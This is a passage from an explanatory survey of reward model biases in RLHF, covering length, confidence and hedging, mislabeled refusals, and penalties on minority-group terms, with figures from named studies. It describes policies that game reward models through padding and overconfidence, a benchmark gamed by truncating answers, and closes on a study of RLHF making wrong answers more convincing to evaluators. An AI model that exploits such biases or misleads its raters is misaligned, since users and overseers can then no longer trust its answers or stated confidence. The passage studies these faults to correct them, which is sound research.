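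A language model next reads five pairs of answers in which a feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model checks the description against 300 new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant. Averaged across seven datasets, using the features to predict people's choices gave 67 per cent of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model gave.

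In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the examples where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The labels are wrong in these cases, so a reward model that fitted them well would learn to reward unsafe answers.

Correct labels could also mislead a reward model. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the gap. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to these prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including on questions about the environment.

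This method finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not have caused people's choices. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method is therefore best used to suggest features for a controlled test.

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to the evaluators as well as the data. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that researchers can trace each score to a small number of features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* applies sparse autoencoders to the preferences of AI judges and finds that they yield much more interpretable features than the alternatives it tested.

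Another approach is to search for the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the method of scoring every possible one-word answer, which researchers later used to show the influence of pretraining. In ten reward models, they found that names for minority groups often received very low scores. They then compared the models' rankings with those from a website whose users had ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but 6,591st on average in the reward models' rankings.

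Christian and colleagues think this probably happens because such terms appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If so, the reward models learned to penalise a group's name instead of the abuse that accompanied it. They did not test this explanation against the training data. Movva and colleagues also question how far results from such unusual prompts apply to ordinary conversations.

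### What the benchmarks measure

Reward model benchmarks usually measure how often a model gives the best answer the highest score. RewardBench 2 does this in several areas, including safety, mathematics and instruction following. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena data, it scored only 8.9 per cent on the safety section, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The low score showed that there was a serious fault, but locating it in the data required an analysis of features. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest refusal feature raised the safety score to 46.2 per cent.

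A reward model can score well on a benchmark overall and still be biased. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time. For school mathematics problems, they compared incorrect answers with concise and padded versions of correct answers, and found a length-related bias in all five models.

RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tests style more directly. The correct and incorrect answers usually come from the same language model, so a reward model cannot succeed just by recognising which answer came from the stronger model. One example is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until somebody looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy with "entanglement" in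 place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each has a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a grid of nine comparisons, which Liu and colleagues group into three levels:

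- **Easy:** the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted.

The gap between a reward model's accuracy on easy and hard comparisons shows how much style affects its choices. In October 2024, Skywork's reward models were among the best of nearly 40 tested, yet their accuracy on the hard comparisons was 46.6 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

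The hard level does not completely isolate style. In the chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones average 406. The long answer may contain one error among many useful facts that the short one omits. A reward model that prefers the long answer has missed the error, but it may be responding to the extra information as well as the extra length.

### Limits of controlled pairs

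Counterfactual pairs can also differ in more than the feature being tested, even after two rewrites. One of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples starts with a sentence saying that exercise improves the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and replaces "stress" with a phrase about cortisol levels, so it adds information and jargon as well as length. In their main example of vagueness, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points, while the specific one is in prose. Since the reward models strongly preferred structure, this difference in format may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

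As Reber and colleagues acknowledge, there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so testers have to read the pairs and judge whether the rewrites are good. They can also measure unintended differences, such as changes in word count or formatting, and drop pairs where these are large.

The human judgements are also uncertain because the samples are small. After Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and fully split votes, 85 to 98 pairs remained for each feature. Length had 89 pairs, so a rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The gaps between reward models and people on length and jargon are too large to be explained by this error, but smaller gaps may not be.

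The judges also disagreed with each other. The study reports 71.9 per cent agreement on length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The lowest possible score is therefore 66.7 per cent, and a score of 71.9 per cent means that only 14 of the 89 pairs had unanimous votes. Different judges might have reversed many of the other 75, so part of the measured miscalibration on length may be noise in the human majority. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7 per cent, but the three judges for vagueness were the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing.

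Controlled pairs change one feature at a time, but a policy in training can change many at once. Lamparth and colleagues emphasise that features such as length and confidence are correlated, and prove that scores on a fixed test set cannot guarantee that a correction has worked. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a policy trained on its scores.

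## Length as a stand-in for quality

In most preference data, the longer of two answers wins more than half the time, though rarely much more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer won 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of the time in three sets of comparisons. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports 66 per cent for a test set of human-rated conversations. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chosen answers in 14 widely used datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones.

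These margins alone don't reveal whether raters like length itself or the content that comes with it.

### Extra information and extra words

Hu and colleagues tried to separate length from quality. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass, and assume that quality grows with the sum of the two. Desirability includes correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with a form of entropy.

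To test this, researchers had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, and then answer them again in various other ways. GPT-4 also judged each new answer against the ordinary one. When the new answer was the ordinary one pasted three times, which added no information, it lost more often than it won. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8 per cent of the time, and concise ones 16.0 per cent.

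The judge's preference for longer answers also had a limit. Against ordinary answers averaging 364 words, answers averaging 146 words won 20.7 per cent of the time. The win rate rose to 71.2 per cent for answers averaging 708 words, then fell to 67.0 per cent for those averaging 913.

Twenty-five people working in the technology industry or in research made the same comparisons, and their choices were similar. They preferred the detailed answers 61.6 per cent of the time and the concise ones 10.8 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges usually chose the shorter version, but the answers in their controlled pairs were meant to have the same content, whereas Hu and colleagues' detailed answers contained more information. People may like additional information but dislike additional words, which would explain both results.

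The entropy measure is a weak point in the analysis because it can't distinguish useful from irrelevant information. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details had about as much information mass as ordinary answers but lost to them badly, so desirability has to account for whatever the entropy measure misses. The experiments are good evidence that desirability and information mass both matter, but they don't establish that the two simply add up.

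Hu and colleagues also gave the concise, ordinary and detailed answers to ten public reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. People ranked the answers in the same order, so this ranking alone is not evidence of a fault.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Researchers had noticed that answers get longer during RLHF, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues made the first thorough study of it. They used three datasets:

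- **WebGPT** contains answers to open-ended questions, compared by people.
- **Stack** contains answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
- **RLCD** contains conversations in which no one judged the answers. A language model wrote the losing answer after an instruction such as to be unhelpful.

For each dataset, the team trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. They grouped the policy's answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If a policy's 100-token and 200-token answers score the same as they did before training, but it now writes mostly 200-token answers, which score higher than the shorter ones, then its average reward has risen entirely because of length.

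| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Average length before PPO (tokens) | Average length after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points, but by only 0.02 points among answers of similar length. The second figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length bands. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain within length bands was 15.1 per cent on WebGPT, 56.5 per cent on Stack and 19.1 per cent on RLCD. Length therefore still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack may be the exception partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length when training began.

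This method counts everything that comes with a longer answer as length, including any useful facts in the extra words, so it doesn't show that 98 per cent of the WebGPT gain was padding.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignored what the answer said:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is the target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 156-token answer earns the full reward of 1, while answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. The researchers used a panel of simulated judges built from OpenAI models to compare the resulting policies with the starting model. They also tried drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest.

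| Method | Win rate on WebGPT | Win rate on Stack | Win rate on RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models. The simulated judges' preference for long answers can explain at most part of this. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Without a KL penalty, the formula led to longer answers, averaging 167 tokens, but they won only 53 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and rambling, so the policy has to add content to reach the target length, though they did not test this directly.

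If training on length can improve answers even though the reward contains no information about quality, a higher win rate after RLHF is poor evidence that the reward model has learned what makes an answer good.

### How a small imbalance becomes a strong preference

The reward models depended on length far more than would be expected from the labels. Within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Yet the longer answer had won only 55.7 per cent of the WebGPT comparisons. A reward model that used only length would match that win rate with a bonus of just 0.23 for the longer answer, compared with 1.39 in the 80-in-100 example.

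A small bonus for length can still determine most of the ranking if the model has learned little else. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5 per cent of unseen choices correctly, while always picking the longer answer would have got 55.7 per cent right. Singhal and colleagues also tracked reward models' predictions on each training comparison over several passes through the data. For most comparisons, the models gave each answer a probability close to 50 per cent. They made confident predictions on only a small number, mostly pairs in which the longer answer had been preferred. Their confident errors nearly always favoured the longer answer.

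The team next balanced the data, removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. As explained earlier, this should remove a length preference that comes from correct but unbalanced labels. The results differed sharply between datasets:

- **On Stack**, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent. The policy trained on the new reward averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's answers, and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57 per cent of the time.
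- **On WebGPT**, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing.
- **On RLCD**, the correlation barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.62.

The Stack result is the most encouraging because it shows that a reward model can learn something better than length from ordinary data once length no longer predicts the winner. On WebGPT there seems to have been little else for the model to learn, though balancing also left fewer comparisons to train on. The RLCD result is harder to explain. Perhaps the model used other features that correlated with length, such as the amount of detail, which balancing length would not remove.

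Changes to PPO were less effective. The team tried strengthening the KL penalty, penalising length, rescaling rewards and removing very long answers from training. Wherever training succeeded, the answers were still longer than the starting model's and earned less reward than under ordinary PPO. The length penalty prevented the reward from rising at all on WebGPT and Stack. Switching to DPO also lengthened the answers on all three datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

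### A reward model with a separate output for length

*ODIN* tries to keep length out of the reward without discarding any comparisons. It replaces the reward model's single output layer with two, called heads, which use the same internal representation of the text. Training and use work as follows:

1. One head gives a quality score, Q, and the other gives a length score, R. The Bradley-Terry loss uses their sum, Q + R, so together they have to predict which answer the rater chose.
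2. A second loss makes the length head track the number of tokens and the quality head ignore it. With corr for the correlation across a batch of answers, this loss is |corr(Q, length)| − corr(R, length). Its lowest possible value is −1, when R rises in a straight line with length and Q is uncorrelated with it.
3. A third loss pushes the weights of the two heads to be orthogonal, meaning that they read different directions in the shared representation. The quality head could satisfy both extra losses by setting its weights to zero, so the method fixes the size of the weights.
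4. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only Q as the reward.

The length head is meant to account for whatever part of the raters' choices length can predict, so that the quality head predicts only the rest.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model on about 22,000 comparisons. A rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for the ordinary model and about 0.01 for ODIN's quality head, while accuracy was only slightly lower for ODIN, at 69.2 per cent compared with 70.1. At answer lengths of about 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated policies trained with ODIN higher than policies of similar length trained on the ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward included a length penalty and its policies received more tuning. Eight students compared the best policies at three matched lengths and preferred ODIN's at each length. Because the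 lengths were matched, this is good evidence that ODIN improved the content of the answers, although the students judged only 60 prompts in each comparison.

ODIN still chose the longer answer more often than the raters did, though less often than the ordinary model. When raters had chosen the longer answer, the ordinary model agreed with them 86.8 per cent of the time and ODIN 82.4 per cent. When they had chosen the shorter one, the figures were 39.3 and 45.4 per cent. Raters chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of these comparisons, so the ordinary model must have chosen it in about 78 per cent and ODIN in about 73 per cent.

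A reward model can favour the longer answer to each prompt even when its scores are uncorrelated with length across prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, with scores of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words, with scores of 0 and 1. The correlation between score and length over the four answers is exactly zero, but the longer answer scores higher on both prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss. A developer who wants to know whether length affects the choice between two answers therefore has to measure its effect within each prompt.

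### Adjusting win rates for length

A reward model's bias towards length can go unnoticed when the judge evaluating the policy shares it, because a policy that has learned to write longer answers will then appear to have improved. The AlpacaEval benchmark had this problem. It uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and scores a chatbot by how often its answers beat those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline's own win rate fell from 50 to 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise, and rose to 64.3 per cent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

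Their solution is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word matters less once the difference is large. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this chatbot. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions.

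A hypothetical chatbot has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.9, and we ignore the instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.9 × tanh(1), or about 0.69, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.29), or 57 per cent. Without the length term, that chance is σ(−0.4), or 40 per cent, so the chatbot seems better than the baseline only because its answer is longer.

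With this adjustment, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent when it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the improvement fell slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 with short answers gained 20 places, while several open models that had been through preference training and wrote long answers lost eight. This is consistent with the developers of those open models having benefited, deliberately or not, from the judge's preference for length.

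The adjustment created a new way to cheat, which is to cut all but the very good answers to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2 per cent.

Hu and colleagues object that length-controlled win rates don't match human preferences. The concise GPT-4 answers had an adjusted win rate of 35.2 per cent, but people preferred them only 10.8 per cent of the time. This comparison isn't quite fair, because people were judging answers of different lengths, while the adjusted rate is an estimate for answers of equal length. Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, offers a better test because it compares each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word band, and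 people made these comparisons too.

| GPT-4's instructions | People's win rate, original references | People's win rate, similar-length references | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The regression reduces the error, measured against the similar-length comparisons, from about 24, 7 and 17 percentage points to about 6, 2 and 10. It still undervalues the answers in the last row. This may be because a regression on length removes some credit for useful content if longer answers are more useful. AdapAlpaca's automatic win rates were within about 1 percentage point of human win rates in all three cases, but it needs a separate set of reference answers for every length band.

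Hu and colleagues used both benchmarks to measure how much DPO improved the Tülu 2 models. DPO made their answers 39 to 45 per cent longer. It raised the win rate of the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Length exaggerated the improvement, but most of it remained after the correction. Singhal and colleagues found that reward gains came mostly from length, but these results show that this isn't true of every gain from preference training.

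### Reward models that penalise length

By 2026, some reward models had the opposite fault of favouring shorter answers. Fein and colleagues found this using school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made much longer without changing whether it is correct. They had a language model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 100 times, picked one correct and one incorrect attempt, and had the same model make the correct one more verbose. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477.

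A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose. The oldest of the five reward models, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose, so it was relying on length rather than correctness. Several of the newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and in some cases they preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

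The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. That is plausible, but they did not compare the same reward model with and without the curation. It is also reasonable for a reward model to give a lower score to a solution that takes 477 words when 171 would do, because people often dislike padding. But it should still score a long-winded correct answer above a short wrong one, because the correct answer is more useful to a child who asks for help with a sum.

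One of these newer models, Skywork's Llama-based reward model, still tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2. The correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. A model can give lower scores to padded answers in mathematics and still score longer answers higher on average, because in a varied benchmark the longer answers may contain more of what the user asked for.

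### Whether reward models still have a general bias towards length

The evidence no longer supports the claim that reward models in general favour long answers. Fein and colleagues had five reward models each score 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 across the models. Singhal and colleagues found correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. The two teams used different prompts and policies, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

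The older results did not hold for every reward model either. Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. PPO with this reward did not make the answers longer. Refusals are usually short and seldom harmful, so brevity can stand in for harmlessness.

Length is easy for a reward model to pick up and is related to almost anything that raters care about, so reward models probably depend on it to some extent. The direction and strength of that dependence vary with the training data and the task. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the longer version far more often than people did, although the models were trained on comparisons from Skywork, which developed three of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested.

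Developers therefore can't safely apply the same length correction to every reward model. Subtracting a fixed amount per word would help a model like the DeBERTa one, but would make some of the newer models reject correct answers even more often. A length penalty can also have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues observed that a policy trained with one expressed more confidence.

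## Confidence as a stand-in for correctness

Confident answers are often correct, so a reward model can learn to reward confidence instead of correctness. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often confident and hedged answers were correct in nine language models available in 2023. They gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions, usually with an instruction to express certainty or uncertainty. Answers with an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain" were right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for answers with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe". Emphatic answers were therefore more likely to be correct, but nearly half of them were wrong.

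### Tone, stated confidence and calibration

An assured tone comes from wording. "It's Canberra" and "I think it's Canberra" give the same answer, but the first sounds more assured. A stated confidence level is an explicit rating, such as "confidence: 8 out of 10". A model is calibrated if, over many answers, those it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

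Readers infer confidence even when an answer doesn't express any. In a trivia game about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI system's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time when the opening was emphatic, about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10 per cent of the time when it was hedged.

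A reward model that favours confidence can worsen a policy's calibration without changing its answers. Suppose a policy gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 60 of 100 hard ones. It states 90 per cent confidence on the easy questions and 60 per cent on the hard ones, so it is perfectly calibrated. A developer then trains it with a reward model that gives a bonus for high stated confidence, and the policy learns to state 90 per cent on the hard questions too. It still gets 150 of the 200 questions right, but it now states 90 per cent confidence on all of them when its accuracy is 75 per cent.

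Researchers often measure this damage with expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, ECE rises from 0 to 15 percentage points. Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, so the stated confidence no longer helps a user decide which answers to check.

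### Errors that raters miss

Assertive wording can hide mistakes from the people who judge answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to be either assertive and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

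| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The percentages are imprecise because they come from only about 60 answers per instruction, but the gap between the two sets of judges grows from about 5 points to 22. The crowdworkers' labels were themselves wrong, so this is good evidence that confidence can cause reward misspecification.

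A separate group of people rated the answers for overall quality, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the ratings, because good answers may also seem more assertive. In another part of the study, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. A policy trained on such ratings could therefore lose more reward by refusing to answer than by getting a fact wrong.

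### Hedging in preference data

Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in four public preference datasets used to train the DeBERTa reward model from the previous section. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected answers and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95 per cent compared with 2.72. The data therefore favoured plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones, and the raters did not seem to want extra certainty.

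Zhou and colleagues interpret the result for hedges as a human bias against uncertainty. But raters who cared only about correctness could have produced the same imbalance if the hedged answers were more often wrong, as Zhou and colleagues found in their tests. A reward model trained on accurate labels might then learn to penalise hedging even in correct answers.

The DeBERTa reward model penalised hedging much more strongly than the small imbalance in the data would suggest. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings gives a 99.7 per cent probability that the plain one is preferred. However, the test responses consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's", with no answer after it. The reward model had probably seen little text like this in training,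 so the gap may be a different size for complete answers.

### Hedged answers and direct answers

Fein and colleagues tested complete answers on the five reward models they had examined for length bias. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank answers in this order:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

Scoring hedged answers between confident right ones and confident wrong ones can give a policy a reason to hedge when it is unsure. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, a hedged wrong answer 0.3 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the policy has a probability p of being right, a confident answer scores p on average and a hedged one scores 0.3 + 0.4p, so confidence scores higher only when p is above 0.5. If the reward model instead gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts 0.4 for any hedge,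 a hedged answer averages p − 0.4, and the policy does better to sound sure however little it knows.

The team took questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They wrote each answer once directly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Overall, all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Skywork's Llama-based model chose the hedged version only 0.7 per cent of the time on school mathematics. The Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA was the only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question collection, choosing the hedged version 62.6 per cent of the time.

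The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

Some penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable because a direct answer is more useful, but that doesn't justify preferring a direct mistake to a hedged one. The preference for directness also depended little on whether the reward model could solve the problem. On school mathematics, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version essentially every time, even on questions where it failed to pick out the correct answer. The team used a single hedging phrase, so the size of the penalty might differ for other phrases.

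### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence instead of tone. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then attached random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models made four kinds of comparison:

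- the original pair, with no confidence scores;
- the chosen answer with low confidence against the rejected answer with high confidence;
- the chosen answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence;
- the rejected answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence.

In the main results, a conventional reward model called ArmoRM and the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO both usually scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in the original pairs. They scored the rejected answer higher much more often when it had high confidence and the chosen answer had low confidence. When both versions contained the same answer, they consistently scored the more confident version higher, even if the original judges had rejected that answer.

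Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack stated confidence scores. The reward models therefore probably didn't learn to prefer high confidence scores by comparing answers that included them. The preference may have carried over from the tone of ordinary answers or from pretraining.

### What training does to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues first compared the confidence that published models stated in their answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, before and after preference training. Stated confidence was spread over a wide range before training with PPO or DPO and concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

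They then trained Llama and Mistral models themselves and tested them on six sets of questions. In one version of PPO, none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-exchange prompts did, so the ordinary reward model also scored the confidence that the policy stated. PPO-M and PPO-C are the team's two proposed corrections. These are the results for the Llama model on CommonsenseQA when it answered without first writing out its reasoning:

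| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 0.59 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 17.3 | 0.58 |
| PPO, some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. With ordinary prompts, the Llama model's ECE fell in 9 of 12 tests (six sets of questions, each with and without written reasoning), partly because accuracy often rose. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the first two rows of the table imply that average confidence rose only from about 92.6 to 93.7 per cent, while accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

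The harm is clearer when the reward model can score stated confidence during training. Expected calibration error (ECE) was then higher than under PPO with ordinary prompts in 9 of the 12 Llama tests. On an object-counting task, the model trained this way had an accuracy of 50.3 per cent, an ECE of 49.7 points and an AUC of 0.5. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUC by stating full confidence in every answer.

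### Two changes to the reward

PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes an existing one and trains it further on chosen and rejected answers, each with a high and a low confidence score attached. The loss is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but each comparison is between two copies of the same answer with different stated confidence, so the reward model can't use length or content to choose between them. It has to learn to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

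PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining answer, and compares this score r with a running average m of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, then

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

If the running average is 2, an answer with a score of 3 receives a reward of 3.8 when the policy stated 90 per cent confidence and 2.2 when it stated 10 per cent. An answer with a score of 1 receives 0.2 at 90 per cent confidence and 1.8 at 10 per cent.

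Both methods usually reduced ECE, with little change in accuracy. They also preserved most of PPO's improvement in conversation. On the ten-point MT-Bench scale, the Llama model scored 7.34 before training, 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. A version of PPO-M for DPO reduced a Mistral model's ECE on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from 29.1 to 10.4 points. More DPO training on the same answers without confidence scores reduced it to 21.2, so part of the improvement came from the extra training.

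These corrections share the weakness of relying on preference as a sign of correctness. If raters chose a confident mistake, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer high confidence in that mistake. PPO-C also has the problem that reward scores are not comparable between prompts, as explained earlier, so a score above the running average may be due to the question rather than the answer.

PPO-C also does not train a policy to state 80 per cent confidence when it has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The reward is linear in s, so the best choice is always 0 per cent if the policy's answer is likely to score below the average, or 100 per cent if it is likely to score above it.

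A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence scores do little to help a user decide which answers to check. After PPO-M, the Mistral model got 88.8 per cent of a set of science questions right when it answered directly, with an ECE of only 1.1 points, but its AUC was 0.51, barely above chance. A model that stated about 89 per cent confidence in every answer would get almost the same results, because its confidence would match its overall accuracy but would be the same for right and wrong answers.

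### When raters approve of more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. They recruited skilled evaluators from universities and the freelancing site Upwork to judge a language model's outputs before and after RLHF. They used the question-answering dataset QuALITY and the programming dataset APPS, where correctness could be checked automatically. They compared correctness, human approval, how often evaluators judged wrongly, and how often they accepted a wrong output as correct (the false positive rate).

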